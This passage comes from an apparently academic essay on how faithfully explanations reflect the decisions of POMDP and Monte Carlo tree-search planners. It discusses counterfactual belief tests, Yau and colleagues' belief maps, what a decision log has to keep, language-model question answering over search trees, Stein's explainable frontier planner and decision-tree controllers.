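They also collected 408 explanations from 54 people who had watched the scenes, and asked 200 others to rate the best of these alongside CEMA's. CEMA's explanations averaged 3.31 out of 5, and the human ones scored 0.16 lower, a difference that was not significant. The raters saw only animations of the traffic, so their ratings show only that CEMA's explanations are about as plausible as good human ones. CEMA's agreement with the planner's designers is better evidence of faithfulness, although the designers were also interpreting the car's behaviour.

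CEMA ranks features by correlation, which can mislead when two features usually occur together. In the lane-change scene, vehicle 1 slows down because it is about to turn right. Slowing and turning will coincide in most of the simulations, so CEMA may give weight to both even if the planner responds only to the speed. An engineer could separate their effects by simulating a vehicle that slows down and then drives straight.

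### Beliefs the planner could never hold

That remedy leads to the main objection to all tests that change one factor at a time. The probabilities in a belief often depend on each other, so changing one alone may create a belief that no series of observations could produce.

Suppose a cleaner may be at work in the corridor. The cleaner always leaves the floor wet and always blocks the way with a cart, so the planner's probabilities for "wet" and "blocked" are always equal. Both are now 0.8. A wet floor adds 3 seconds to the trip through the corridor and a blockage adds 20, so the expected time is 10 + 2.4 + 16 = 28.4 seconds, and the robot takes the long way. To test whether the water or the cart was the reason, we can lower "blocked" to 0.1 and leave "wet" at 0.8. The expected time falls to 14.4 seconds, and the robot goes in. But the planner could never have this pair of probabilities,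 because its model has no wet floor without a cart.

One reply is that the test is about how the program calculates, so it can use probabilities that would never occur in the corridor. This planner multiplies each probability by its own penalty and adds the results, so its formula works for any pair of numbers. Even the simple corridor example relied on this, since the camera's readings could bring p to 0.3 or about 0.16 but never to 0.2. The calculation at 0.2 is still a sound guide to how the planner works.

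This reply fails for a planner that uses a neural network trained only on beliefs that occurred in practice. Such a network has never received "wet" at 0.8 with "blocked" at 0.1, so its output for that pair may reveal nothing about how it handles ordinary beliefs. A stored policy may have no entry for the pair. Nashed and colleagues raise a related problem in their own method, where directly changing the value of a later state makes that value inconsistent with the rewards and probabilities that produced it.

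An engineer can avoid impossible beliefs by changing an observation and updating the robot's beliefs with Bayes' rule. If the robot had not heard a vacuum cleaner, both probabilities might have fallen to 0.1, and the robot would have gone in at 12.3 seconds. CEMA's simulations have a similar advantage because they change the course of events and then compute what follows. The drawback is that related factors change together, so the changed observation shows that the vacuum cleaner mattered, but not whether the water or the cart did.

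Nashed and colleagues suggest another approach for outcome probabilities that follow a common rule. If a robot is equally likely to slip on every square of a map, they change that one probability instead of changing each square's probability separately. This keeps every version of the model they test consistent and makes the search much faster. The resulting explanation can name slipping as a cause, but not slipping on a particular square.

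To separate the effect of the water from that of the cart, the engineer can change the penalties without changing the planner's belief. With no penalty for a blockage, going in takes 12.4 seconds and the robot goes in. With no penalty for a wet floor, going in takes 26 seconds and the robot still goes round. The cart was therefore the reason, and throughout the test the planner had a belief it could really hold. This test requires a separate penalty for each factor. If the planner has a single penalty for "cleaner in the corridor", the engineer can't divide it between the water and the cart, and a faithful explanation would name only the cleaner.

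## What can be recovered after the decision has been made?

An engineer can change a penalty and rerun the planner only while the planner, its belief and its model are still available. Questions about a robot's choice often come later, from a passenger who complains the next day or an investigator who examines the robot after an accident. By then the planner has replaced its belief many times, so what anyone can establish about the choice depends on what the program stored at the time.

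Some programs store only action values. Suppose the only record of a decision is the planner's value for going straight into the corridor, 16 seconds. At p = 0.3, this is the average of a 70% chance of taking 10 seconds and a 30% chance of taking 30. A corridor that was never blocked, but always so crowded that the trip took 16 seconds, would have the same value. We therefore can't tell from the stored value whether the planner expected a possible blockage or a crowd.

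### Two futures with the same value

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove a result of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns action values by trial and error. They want to explain an action by the future the agent expected from it.

In their example, an agent starts at a junction and moves to either an upper or a lower node. At each node, one action earns 2 points and the other earns 1. No other action earns points. Once the agent has learned the best values, the value of the junction is 2. The agent can get those 2 points through either node, so the value doesn't show which route it expects to take. Any procedure that receives only the value must give the same answer for both routes, and will be wrong for one of them.

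Yau and colleagues conclude that no post hoc method can recover expected futures from an agent trained in the usual way whenever the problem has more than one optimal policy. The example supports a narrower conclusion, because someone with the whole table of values and a plan of the junction could trace the expected route for each first move. They could see, for instance, that moving up leads to the upper node, where the best action earns 2.

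Tracing the route works only if the agent learned its values in the world that the plan describes. Yau and colleagues note that this condition can fail because the training environment was different, the learning method was biased, or the agent learned from an unrepresentative store of past experience. In such cases, a simulation run afterwards shows what will happen to the agent, which can differ from the outcomes summarised in its values.

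### A map of expected visits

Their remedy is to record the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside each action value Q(s, a), the program keeps a table H(s, a) with the number of times the agent can expect to visit each state and take each action there, counting later visits for less if there is a discount. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the program updates both:

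Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here a′ is the best next action according to Q, and α sets how much each new experience changes the old estimate. The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else.

The two records are consistent if multiplying every expected visit by its reward and adding the results gives the action value:

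Σ H(s, a)[x, u] × R(x, u) = Q(s, a)

The sum runs over all states x and actions u. If both tables start at zero, the equation holds initially, and it continues to hold because each update changes both tables by the same rule. In the branching example, the map for moving up contains one visit to the start, worth 0, and one to the better action at the upper node, worth 2. The map for moving down also adds up to 2, but its second visit is at the lower node, so the maps distinguish two futures that have the same value.

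H, which Yau and colleagues call a "belief map", records expected visits to future states. It isn't a belief in the POMDP sense, because it doesn't give probabilities for present facts and no part of the state is hidden from their agents.

The method was tested on blackjack with two agents, one well trained and one that had learned from a small, fixed collection of past play. In the example hand, the player's cards total 7 and the dealer shows 5. The poorly trained agent's map exaggerates the chance of going over 21 after taking another card, so the agent stops drawing too early. A simulation with the real odds would leave out the exaggerated risk that lowered the value of drawing. If the agent said "I stopped because I expected to go over 21", it would be accurately reporting a mistaken expectation.

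In a pole-balancing task, rerunning the simulation from the same start always produced the same movements. But the agent had received only rounded measurements, so its map spread over many possible futures. Someone relying on the rerun would have wrongly concluded that the agent was certain about what would happen. In a simulated taxi task, the maps for the two best actions showed different routes of equal value, so the ambiguity also arises in problems that weren't designed to produce it.

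The guarantee applies to tables that start at zero. A neural network starts from random numbers, so its map only approximates the futures behind its values. Yau and colleagues warn that this could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent. The program also has to maintain the map from the beginning of training.

### Planners that keep a model

The theorem doesn't cover a planner that keeps its model and calculations. If the corridor planner's belief and costs are still stored, anyone can recompute the value of 13.4 for looking and see both futures that contributed to it.

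But the belief and the model are enough to explain a choice only if the planner calculated its values exactly, which planners for large problems can't do. Baier and Kaisers (2021) argue in *Towards Explainable MCTS* that when search time is limited, the model alone cannot fully explain the choice. Two runs of the same search on the same problem may pick different actions.

The search they discuss, Monte Carlo tree search, estimates the value of an action by simulating many possible futures and averaging the results. Silver and Veness extended it to hidden states in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. Their method, POMCP, needs only a simulator that returns a next state, an observation and a reward. One of their test problems, a version of Pac-Man with a limited view, has about 10⁵⁶ states, far too many for a program to list the probability of each. POMCP therefore stores the belief as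 a collection of sample states, called particles. For example, a belief of 0.3 that the corridor is blocked might be stored as 1,000 particles, with the corridor blocked in 300 of them.

To choose an action, POMCP repeats these steps until its time runs out:

1. It draws one particle at random and treats it as the true state for this simulation.
2. It moves down a tree of possible histories, each a sequence of actions and observations. At each history it picks the action with the best average result so far plus a bonus for actions that it has rarely tried.
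3. When the simulation reaches a history that isn't yet in the tree, it adds a node there and finishes the simulation with a simple rule, such as choosing actions at random.
4. It adds the simulation's result to the running averages of the actions it passed through, and increases their counts.

In terms of rewards, the quantity that step 2 maximises is

V(ha) + c √(log N(h) ÷ N(ha))

where V(ha) is the average result of taking action a after history h, N counts visits and c sets the size of the bonus. When the time is up, the robot takes the action with the best average, this time without the bonus.

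The tree therefore stores far more than a single action value. For each history, it contains a visit count, an average result and a set of particles, as *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) also describes. A program could use this data to report how often the search tried the long way, what happened in those simulations and which hidden states they started from.

POMCP discards most of this record once the robot has acted and received an observation. It keeps the branch that matches what happened and deletes the rest. If the robot looks round the corner, for example, POMCP deletes the simulations of going straight in. So if someone later asks "Why didn't you go straight in?", the evidence the planner used to reject that action is gone unless an engineer arranged to save it.

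### Ten simulated corridors

A sample that happens to contain no blockages can send the robot straight in, as in the earlier example with five simulated trips. Suppose the corridor planner draws ten states from its belief of p = 0.3 and tries all three actions on each. The chance that none of the ten states contains a blockage is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. In that case the robot goes straight in, because going in averages 10 seconds, looking 11 and the long way 18. If between one and eight of the states had contained a blockage, the robot would have looked, which is the best action according to the exact calculation.

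When asked afterwards, the robot produces the explanation "I thought there was a 30% chance of a blockage, and I went straight in because that was quickest." The 30% is an accurate report of its belief, but the planner didn't use that figure when it compared actions. It compared averages from a sample that contained no blockages. The belief had an effect only earlier, when it set the odds of a blockage being drawn into the sample.

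It is also harder here to test whether a belief made a difference to the action. Rerunning the planner with p at 0.5 and fresh random numbers doesn't show that the lower probability was the reason the robot went in. The robot will almost certainly look in that rerun, but it also looks about 97% of the time when p stays at 0.3. To separate the effect of the belief from the effect of chance, the engineer has to reuse the random numbers from the original run.

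Suppose the program picks a random number between 0 and 1 for each simulated trip and blocks the corridor if the number is below p. If the smallest of the ten numbers was 0.35, this run would have sent the robot in at any p up to 0.35. A planner with exact values would have sent it in only at p up to 0.083. A faithful explanation would be "I went straight in because none of my ten simulated trips met a blockage, although I put the chance of one at 30%."

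Larger samples make this mistake very rare. With a hundred draws, the chance that the robot goes in because too few of them contain a blockage is below one in a million. Rare hazards are harder to cover. If there is a 0.1% chance that workers have removed the floor, a planner that draws 1,000 states misses that possibility about 37% of the time. In those cases, "I considered the risk of a missing floor" would be false, even if the belief contained the right probability.

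POMCP draws a new state for every simulation. According to *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026), DESPOT and AdaOPS instead search over a fixed set of sampled scenarios, much as the corridor planner does with its ten states. *DESPOT* (2016) describes the risk of overfitting, in which a plan suits the sample better than it suits the world, and the method includes a correction for it. That correction can also affect which action is chosen, so an explanation based only on the belief and the costs would leave it out.

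Some newer planners guide their search with neural networks. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* describes one, BetaZero, whose networks receive only the mean and standard deviation of certain features of the particles. Suppose the features are whether each of two cells contains an obstacle. A belief that exactly one does, with even odds for which, gives each cell a 50% chance. So does a belief that either both do or neither does, again with even odds. The networks would receive the same numbers in both cases, so the explanation "I tried this route first because only one cell could be blocked" could match the particles and still be wrong about what guided the search.

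### Which number decided the choice

A search tree contains several statistics for each action, and programs use different ones to make the final choice. POMCP chooses the action with the best average, while other versions of tree search choose the one they tried most often. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that plays board games and identifies the statistic behind a move. According to its explanation of a move in Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, the chosen move had an estimated 54.04% chance of winning, while another move had an estimate 0.02% higher but had been tried less often. A program that picked the best average would have played the other move from the same tree.

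This kind of explanation describes the computation that ran, but the program selects which facts to report with a separate set of rules, and those can fail too. In a game of Gomoku, the explanation lists 95 moves with higher estimated chances of winning than the chosen one, the best of them at 100%. Most players would prefer to hear "I chose this move because it was the most likely to win", but that would be false. The explanation attributes the choice to a second score, which averages every simulation in which a move appeared at any point. The 100% move was 2.94% worse on that score. A 100% estimate in a balanced position probably comes from a few lucky simulations. If so, that move's low visit count may have mattered more than the second score. An engineer could check by working out which move each statistic would have selected on its own.

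### Questions put to a search tree

Few people could read a search tree built from thousands of simulations, so researchers have built programs that answer questions about it. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes one for a planner that assigns passengers to shared vehicles. A dispatcher can ask whether a passenger will be late, why the planner didn't choose another vehicle, or what would happen with that vehicle.

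The program turns each question into a formula that it can check against the tree. "Will the passenger be late?" becomes AG(estimated time ≤ requested time + allowed delay), where A means "in every branch" and G means "at every point along it". The program then marks each node that breaks the condition and fills in a template with the results. In one example, the answer is that the passenger may arrive 19 to 27 minutes late, about 10% of the time.

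*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the question templates with a language model, so users can ask in their own words. The model sorts each question about a decision into one of 26 types and writes a formula, which ordinary code evaluates. An answer may need a single node, averages over many nodes, or a logical comparison of two branches. A language model then puts the result into words.

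The researchers tested this system on 620 questions, for which they wrote the reference answers themselves. Using a GPT model, the system scored 72.1% for factual consistency on first attempts, and using Llama 3.1 it scored 67.9%. GPT-4o alone scored 42.3% and Llama 3.1 alone 25.8%. Checking the tree makes the sentences more accurate, but the scores don't show whether the facts in an answer decided the assignment.

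Suppose a dispatcher asks why the planner did not choose the green vehicle. The 2024 program first checks for broken constraints, such as a passenger limit, and compares efficiency only if it finds none. If the green vehicle was both full and too far away, the answer mentions only that it was full, and the dispatcher will expect the planner to send it to the next passenger once somebody gets off.

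Percentages from a search tree can also mislead, because the tree includes simulations of bad actions as well as good ones and so isn't a fair sample of what will happen. Suppose the corridor planner simulates 1,000 trips. In 900 the robot looks first, in 60 it goes straight in, and in 40 it takes the long way. About 18 of the simulated trips, or 1.8%, run into a blockage. But a robot that looks first and then follows its best plan never runs into one, so it would be wrong to report 1.8% as its chance of meeting a blockage.

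### Evidence computed afterwards

Tree search spends little time on actions that start badly, so the tree may hold almost nothing about the alternative a user asks about. When that happens, the 2024 program runs more simulations from that point. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same remedy in a system without logic formulas. The system saves the tree at each decision, and a language model identifies the state, action or path a question concerns. A rule-based check, with a person involved, then determines whether the tree holds enough evidence. If it doesn't, the planner expands the relevant branch before the language model writes the answer.

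Lu and colleagues tested the system on 21 questions about an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake with holes in it. The system identified the right state in 20 questions and the right action in 15, and the check for sufficient evidence was correct every time. The researchers also checked whether each written answer mentioned the key facts, such as the agent's decision and the risks, and 15 of the 21 answers passed every check.

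The paper's sample answer shows what a keyword search can miss. It gives the reason for going left as left having the best average value, −0.733 against −0.761 for right and −0.789 for down, and the reason for rejecting down as a high risk rate of 34.1%. A few lines later, it lists the risk as 78.4% for down and 58.4% for left. If 34.1% were right, down would have been safer than left. A keyword search would still accept the answer because it mentions risk. The average values alone are also enough to explain the choice, since risk affected it only through the simulated falls that lowered those averages.

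Expansion raises a different problem because it adds simulations that did not exist when the planner chose. Suppose someone asks the robot that went straight in after ten lucky draws why it didn't look first. Because ten simulations are too few, the system runs 10,000 more for looking. The average for looking rises from 11 to about 13.4, while the average for going in stays at 10 because nobody asked about it. The robot then says, "I went straight in because it took 10 seconds and looking took 13.4."

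The robot chose its action by comparing 10 with 11. The later expansion improved only one of these estimates, which made a mistaken choice look comfortably better than the alternative. If the system had expanded both branches, the figures would have been about 16 and 13.4, and the dispute would have ended with the robot's action looking wrong. Figures computed after the robot went in can't be the reason it did so, whether the system expanded one branch or both.

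Calculations made after the decision can still be useful as explanations. Adding up visits already in the tree makes the old evidence readable without adding to it. New simulations can answer other questions, such as whether the action was a good one or whether a longer search would have changed it. These questions may matter more to a dispatcher deciding whether to overrule the planner. In the study by An and colleagues, 82 people rated answers with expanded trees slightly higher than the other two kinds for showing how accurate the planner was, at 4.08 out of 5 against 3.98 and 3.96.

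A faithful answer has to separate the evidence the planner had when it decided from the evidence it gathered later. For an action that the search abandoned early, the answer might be "I tried the green vehicle twice, and both simulations went badly. In 10,000 simulations I have run since, it did no better." Baier and Kaisers suggest something similar to the first half of this answer, where their program can report that it explored one action much less than another because that action seemed less promising, and that it is therefore less certain about that action. Running more simulations would hide this limited exploration, which was part of the decision.

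### Rules fitted to past decisions

Another approach looks for patterns in a planner's recorded beliefs and actions instead of examining its search tree. In *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2020) asked an expert to state a rule with unspecified values, such as "the robot goes fast when the probability of a clear path is at least x". A solver then finds the values that make the rule fit as many recorded decisions as possible.

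They applied this to a robot that chooses its speed along a path with an unknown density of obstacles. The fitted rule had three alternatives. The simplest was that the robot goes fast when the probability of a clear segment is at least 0.910. Of 3,500 decisions, 33 broke the rule. Most were close to its boundary, but the method flagged four as unexpected. In one, the planner gave almost equal probabilities to a clear, a lightly obstructed and a heavily obstructed segment, but still sent the robot at full speed.

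The researchers had deliberately set the planner's range of possible rewards to 90 instead of 103. This setting affects how long the search keeps trying alternatives, and if it is too low, the search can settle on a poor action too soon. The rule helped to find the decision, but explaining the fast move by the planner's belief would have been unfaithful because the cause was in the search settings.

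A rule inferred from a planner's decisions isn't the planner's reason for them, even if it fits every one. In the tiger problem, Mazzi and colleagues obtained a rule that the agent listens while its probability for either side is at most 0.847 and opens a door at 0.966 or above. With a sensor that is right 85% of the time, a lead of one observation for one side puts its probability at 0.85, and a lead of two puts it at about 0.97. No recorded belief fell between these values. The agent might have opened a door at 0.90 if its belief had reached that figure, so the record doesn't support the explanation "I listened because I was less than 96.6% sure." The planner also chose its actions by comparing simulated results, without using the rule.

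Castellini, Marchesini and colleagues, in *Explaining the influence of prior knowledge on POMCP policies*, used two measures to analyze a similar robot's behavior. One is the distance between the planner's belief and the true state. The other is the mutual information between a segment's difficulty and the robot's speed, which is high when the difficulty helps predict the speed. They compared a standard planner with one given the information that two segments were probably alike and with an "oracle" given every segment's difficulty. With better information, the belief was closer to the true state and the mutual information was higher.

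On easy segments, where no speed could cause a collision, the standard planner chose high speed 35% of the time, the partly informed planner 46% and the oracle 79%. Castellini and colleagues reasonably attribute these differences to knowledge. But the oracle knew how difficult each segment was, and it still chose a lower speed in 23 of 109 cases, although high speed was always best on easy segments. Those choices most likely came from errors in the search, even with 32,768 simulations for each decision. If the standard planner makes the same kind of error, the explanation "I slowed down because I was unsure how difficult the segment was" will sometimes be false, even where it seems most natural.

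### The best policy and the search that ran

In all these cases, an explanation might describe the optimal policy, which follows from the belief and the model, or the approximate computation that picked the action. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, make a related distinction between explaining a sequence of decisions, explaining the algorithm and explaining the environment, and they associate explanations of the algorithm with more technical users.

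The optimal policy often explains a robot's action well enough for a passenger. Silver and Veness prove that, with a correct belief and a suitable bonus, POMCP's values approach the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows. When the search has found the best action by a wide margin, "looking had the lowest expected cost" describes both the policy and the search. But the robot that went straight in after ten draws didn't take the optimal action, so the optimal policy doesn't explain what it did.

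An engineer can test how well the belief and the costs explain an action by restoring the saved belief and running the search 100 times with new random numbers. If the robot chooses to look in 97 of the runs, the belief and the costs are a sound explanation for looking. If the original action appears in only 3, they can't be the whole reason for it, and the engineer should examine the original sample. The repeated runs measure how typical the choice was, but the engineer needs the records of the original run to learn what happened in it.

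### What a log has to keep

For the robot that went straight in, each addition to the log answers a further question:

| Added to the log | What someone can then establish |
|---|---|
| The action | the robot went straight in |
| The action values | going in averaged 10 seconds, looking 11 and the long way 18 |
| The belief and the model | exact values would have been 16, 13.4 and 18, so the search had made an error |
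| The sampled states | none of the ten contained a blockage, which caused the error |
| The rule for the final choice | the planner took the action with the lowest average |

The program has to save the action values and visit counts before it deletes the rejected branches. It should also save the particles themselves, because a summary such as "30% blocked" loses the connections between hidden facts. Particles can become less varied over a long run, and Silver and Veness suggest adding new ones by altering existing ones. If the program did this just before the decision, the log should record it, because part of the belief came from the altered particles.

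Saving every tree could take a lot of space. It takes less space to save what someone would need to rebuild the tree: the particles, the model version, the search settings and the random seed. The log should also include the number of completed simulations, since POMCP stops when its time runs out and a faster computer would complete more of them. If neural networks guided the search, rebuilding the tree also requires the versions of those networks that were in use at the time.

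The program in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) queries the planner DESPOT for the best action after many different sequences of observations. It stores each answer, partly because sampling could produce a different one next time, so a new query can't replace a record of the original answer. The stored answers determine what the policy does, but they don't include sampled scenarios or values, so they wouldn't explain why DESPOT chose one action over another.

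After rebuilding a search tree, the engineer should compare its action values and visit counts with the logged ones. If they differ, the rebuilt search is not the one that moved the robot. A matching action alone is weak evidence that the searches are the same, since a search with different samples would usually choose the same action.

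## Can the explanation be part of the decision procedure?

A log preserves the evidence behind a choice, but someone still has to work out the reason from it. Some researchers try to avoid that step by building the explanation into the planner, much as Yau and colleagues had their agents record expected visits during learning.

"Built in" can mean several things. The planner may compare its actions in terms that people use, such as the chance that a hallway leads to the exit. The whole controller may be small enough for a person to read it and work out the next action by hand. Or the procedure that generates the explanations may also train the planner, in the hope that bad explanations will show up as bad performance. A system can have one of these properties without the others.

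### Choosing between frontiers

Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, describes a robot that has to reach a goal in a building it has only partly mapped. The robot chooses between frontiers, which are boundaries between mapped and unseen space, such as a classroom door or the far end of a hallway. For each frontier a, a neural network takes a panoramic image, with the relative positions of the goal and the frontier, and estimates three quantities:

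- P(a), the chance that the frontier leads to the goal
- S(a), the cost of reaching the goal through it if it does
- F(a), the cost of exploring the region and turning back if it doesn't

With D(a) for the cost of getting to the frontier across mapped space, the expected cost of trying it first is

Q(b, a) = D(a) + P(a) S(a) + [1 − P(a)] × [F(a) + min Q(b̃, a′)]

The minimum runs over the remaining frontiers a′, and b̃ is the belief after the robot has found a dead end beyond a. The planner picks the frontier with the lowest Q, moves a short way towards it, and repeats the calculation as the map grows.

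The corridor fits this equation if the corner is closed, so that the robot can't look first. The short corridor has a 70% chance of leading to the goal and takes 10 seconds if it does. If it is blocked, the robot loses 12 seconds and then needs 18 for the long way. The expected time is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (12 + 18) = 16 seconds, the same figure as before. The robot goes in because the long way takes 18 seconds.

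Stein chose this design because it meets three conditions for an interpretable planner. The options are like those a person would describe, the planner explicitly works out what each could lead to, and it needs only a few understandable numbers to do so. A planner that chose between turning 5 and 10 degrees to the left would fail the first condition, because knowing why it preferred one angle would tell people little about where the robot was going.

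### The beliefs that would have changed the choice

This planner always chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, so giving that as the reason doesn't distinguish one choice from another. Stein's program therefore answers the narrower question of why the robot didn't choose another frontier, by looking for beliefs that would have made the robot choose it.

In the corridor example, the long way is expected to take 2 seconds longer than going in. If only the chance of getting through the corridor can change, the planner switches to the long way when that chance falls below 60%. The explanation would be "I believed the corridor had a 70% chance of leading to the goal. I would have taken the long way if I had believed the chance was below 60%."

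On a real map there may be a dozen frontiers, with three estimates each, and all the estimates come from one network. The program searches by gradient descent, the method that engineers normally use to train networks:

1. It calculates how much more the frontier in the question costs than the chosen one.
2. It adjusts the network's weights slightly, in the direction that shrinks this difference.
3. It runs the network again to get new estimates for every frontier, and recalculates the costs.
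4. It repeats these steps until the frontier in the question costs less.

The explanation consists of the differences between the original estimates and the final ones. To keep it short, the program ranks the estimates by how much each contributes to the change in the cost difference and uses only the top few, usually four, to guide the adjustments. A template then turns those few into sentences, as in the town-search robot.

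In one maze, green markings on the ground showed the only route to the goal, but a poorly trained robot went elsewhere. It explained that it would have taken the green route if it had believed that its chosen frontier was much less likely to lead to the goal (36% instead of 98%) and the green one slightly more likely (94% instead of 86%). The other two changes were small adjustments to the costs. An engineer can see from this that the robot's main mistake was the 98% estimate.

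### Training the planner with its explanations

Stein trains the network with almost the same procedure that explains a decision. The training data come from 1,000 trips in each kind of environment. At every step of a trip, an oracle with the complete map supplies the best frontier. During training, the program takes one step of the explanation search towards the oracle's choice, then moves on to another example. To explain a single decision, it repeats that search step on one example until the choice flips.

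Stein tested the planners on 1,000 new trips in simulated mazes and another 1,000 in simulated university buildings, based on real floor plans:

| Planner | Average distance, mazes | Average distance, university buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by explaining, all estimates | 14.94 | 43.52 |
| Trained by explaining, four most important estimates | 14.94 | 42.46 |
| Learned, without the explaining step | 19.17 | 44.34 |
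| No learning; treats unseen space as empty | 19.45 | 46.70 |

With four estimates, trips were 23.2% shorter in the mazes and 9.1% shorter in the buildings than without learning. But the gap between 14.94 and 19.17 overstates the explaining step's contribution. All the learned planners also had ordinary training on whether each frontier led to the goal, and Stein reports that a high weight on this training is enough for good performance in the mazes. Stein cut that weight by a factor of 40 to show the effect of the explaining step. The comparison in the buildings is fairer, but each planner was trained only once, so the smaller differences there could be due to chance.

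Stein also tested whether individual explanations could correct mistakes, using the 50 building trips on which the four-estimate planner had done worst compared with the planner that doesn't learn. On each trip, the program generated one explanation at the start of the longest stretch of bad choices, with the oracle supplying the better frontier. The robot kept the adjusted network for the rest of the trip.

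| Correction | Average distance over the 50 trips | Successful corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 124.24 | – |
| Using four estimates | 93.77 | 37 |
| Using all estimates | 92.81 | 43 |

These are large improvements, although the planner without learning needed only 85.05 on the same trips. Some corrections failed because the search stalled before the choice flipped, or because it reached impossible values such as a negative cost.

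Stein treats performance as an objective measure of how useful the explanations are. But the training and the corrections both use the adjustments to the weights, not the sentences the program composes from them. The results are good evidence that these adjustments improve the planner, but they don't show whether a person could find the mistake by reading the explanation. Stein lists that as a question for future study.

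### Are the explanations accurate by construction?

Stein argues that the explanations are accurate by construction because the program computes them from the planner's own equation and network. The argument is sound for the original estimates, which the template copies from the planner's memory. The explanation's claim about what would have changed the choice is less secure.

All the estimates depend on the same weights, so an adjustment meant to change four of them changes the others too. Stein acknowledges this and replies that adjusting the network until the reported estimates reach their new values would still flip the choice. That is true, but a listener who is told about four changes will assume that everything else stayed the same.

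Suppose the search in the corridor lowers both the chance of getting through, from 70% to 64%, and the cost of the long way, from 18 to 16.5. Going in would then cost 16.66, slightly more than the long way, so the robot takes the long way. If the program reports only the first change, the explanation is "I would have taken the long way if I had believed that the corridor had a 64% chance of leading to the goal." But with that change alone, going in would cost 17.2 and the long way still 18, so the robot would go in. An engineer can catch this error by putting only the reported figures into the cost equation and checking whether the choice flips.

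The ranking of estimates also depends on how the network calculates them, not just on how much they affect the choice. The network calculates each probability with a function that flattens out near 0 and 1, so the same small change in the function's input moves a probability of 98% about 13 times less than one of 50%. An estimate near certainty can therefore rank low even when the cost comparison depends on it heavily. Two networks could also give the same estimates for every frontier, so that the planner makes the same comparison, but produce different explanations because their weights differ. This dependence on the weights is reasonable if the purpose is to correct the network, but it adds something to the account of the robot's choice that played no part in the comparison.

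The planner's "likelihoods" may not be reliable forecasts. The planner assumes that exploring beyond a frontier reveals the whole region and that unseen space contains no loops. Stein warns that, to perform well, the robot may have to "cheat" with artificially high likelihoods so that it doesn't miss possible routes. Suppose the network assigns a 90% likelihood to a type of doorway that leads to the goal only half the time. The explanation "I chose the doorway because I gave it a 90% chance of leading to the goal" would match the planner's record and correctly report the number that drove the choice, but the 90% would be wrong as a forecast.

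Counting how often frontiers rated at 90% actually lead to the goal would expose the distortion. Training can also limit it. *Data-Efficient Policy Selection for Navigation in Partial Maps via Subgoal-Based Abstraction* (2023) uses ordinary supervised learning to fit the same kind of planner's three estimates to recorded outcomes instead of to the oracle's choices. Stein's planners had some of this training too, but Stein cut it by a factor of 40 in the mazes.

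The explanation built into Stein's planner also covers only its choice between frontiers, not the estimates behind that choice. It doesn't show why the wrong route was given 98%, because the network that computes this number from the image is opaque. The network may have missed the green markings or responded to something else in the picture.

### Controllers small enough to read

Kaelbling and colleagues' diagram for the tiger problem is a finite-state controller small enough for a person to read in full. Such a controller has modes that serve as its memory. In each mode, one table gives the action for every observation and another gives the next mode. For larger problems, the tables are far too long to read. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) replaces each table with a decision tree, a series of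 yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer.

One of their examples is a mouse in a maze that can observe only the walls around it, so several places look alike. Each wall pattern is labelled with a colour. In its first mode, the mouse goes up on "blue" and left on "yellow" or "cyan". Once it observes "green" or "white", it switches to its second mode, in which it goes right on "green" or "yellow" and down on "white" or "blue". Blue leads to opposite moves in the two modes, so a faithful explanation has to mention the mode as well as the walls.

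The trees reproduce the tables exactly, so the mouse performs as well as before. They are its decision procedure only if the engineer installs them in place of the tables. None of the trees tests whether the mouse can go up, so a mouse that runs on them decides without using that fact. If the mouse runs on the tables, the trees show only that its actions can be predicted without that fact. Installing the trees also has a practical advantage, since they work as simple if-then code and run faster than a search through the tables.

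A person can read off the rules without understanding the behaviour. In another example, a rover crosses a slippery six-by-six grid with a limited supply of fuel. The original controller had 50 rows for actions and 555 for changes of mode, and the trees for changes of mode were more than 12 times smaller. From the trees, Azeem and colleagues could see that the rover goes south, then east, then north to the wall and west to the wall. They had to work out for themselves that it was going in circles, returning to refuel until it happened to reach a second fuel station. They regard the trees as a first step towards an explanation, and they judged success by whether they themselves had a moment of insight.

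Many of the trees are also still too large. In one set of problems, the trees for changes of mode were on average 13.5 times smaller than the tables, but the trees for actions were only 1.7 times smaller. One problem went from 176,714 table rows to 19,551 tree nodes, and a more compact version still had 11,549 nodes. Nobody could read that as an explanation of the whole controller, though a person might follow the questions that led to a single action.

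Even a short tree has the same limit as the stored rule for the corridor, because it leaves out the comparison that justifies its rules. Azeem and colleagues built a controller for treating heart disease that recommends an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. A faithful explanation could cite the test but not the balance of benefit and risk, so a doctor couldn't use the tree to check whether that balance suits a particular patient. In some later situations, the controller picks between treatments at random, and Azeem and colleagues recommend combining it with human expertise.

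### Separate explanations or readable models

By the early 1990s, researchers working on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, were already arguing about whether an explanation should follow the decision procedure at all. The usual explanation was a trace of the rules the program had applied. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, objected that a trace suits the engineers who maintain a system much better than the people who use it. They proposed a separate program that reorganises the reasoning and adds further knowledge of the subject.

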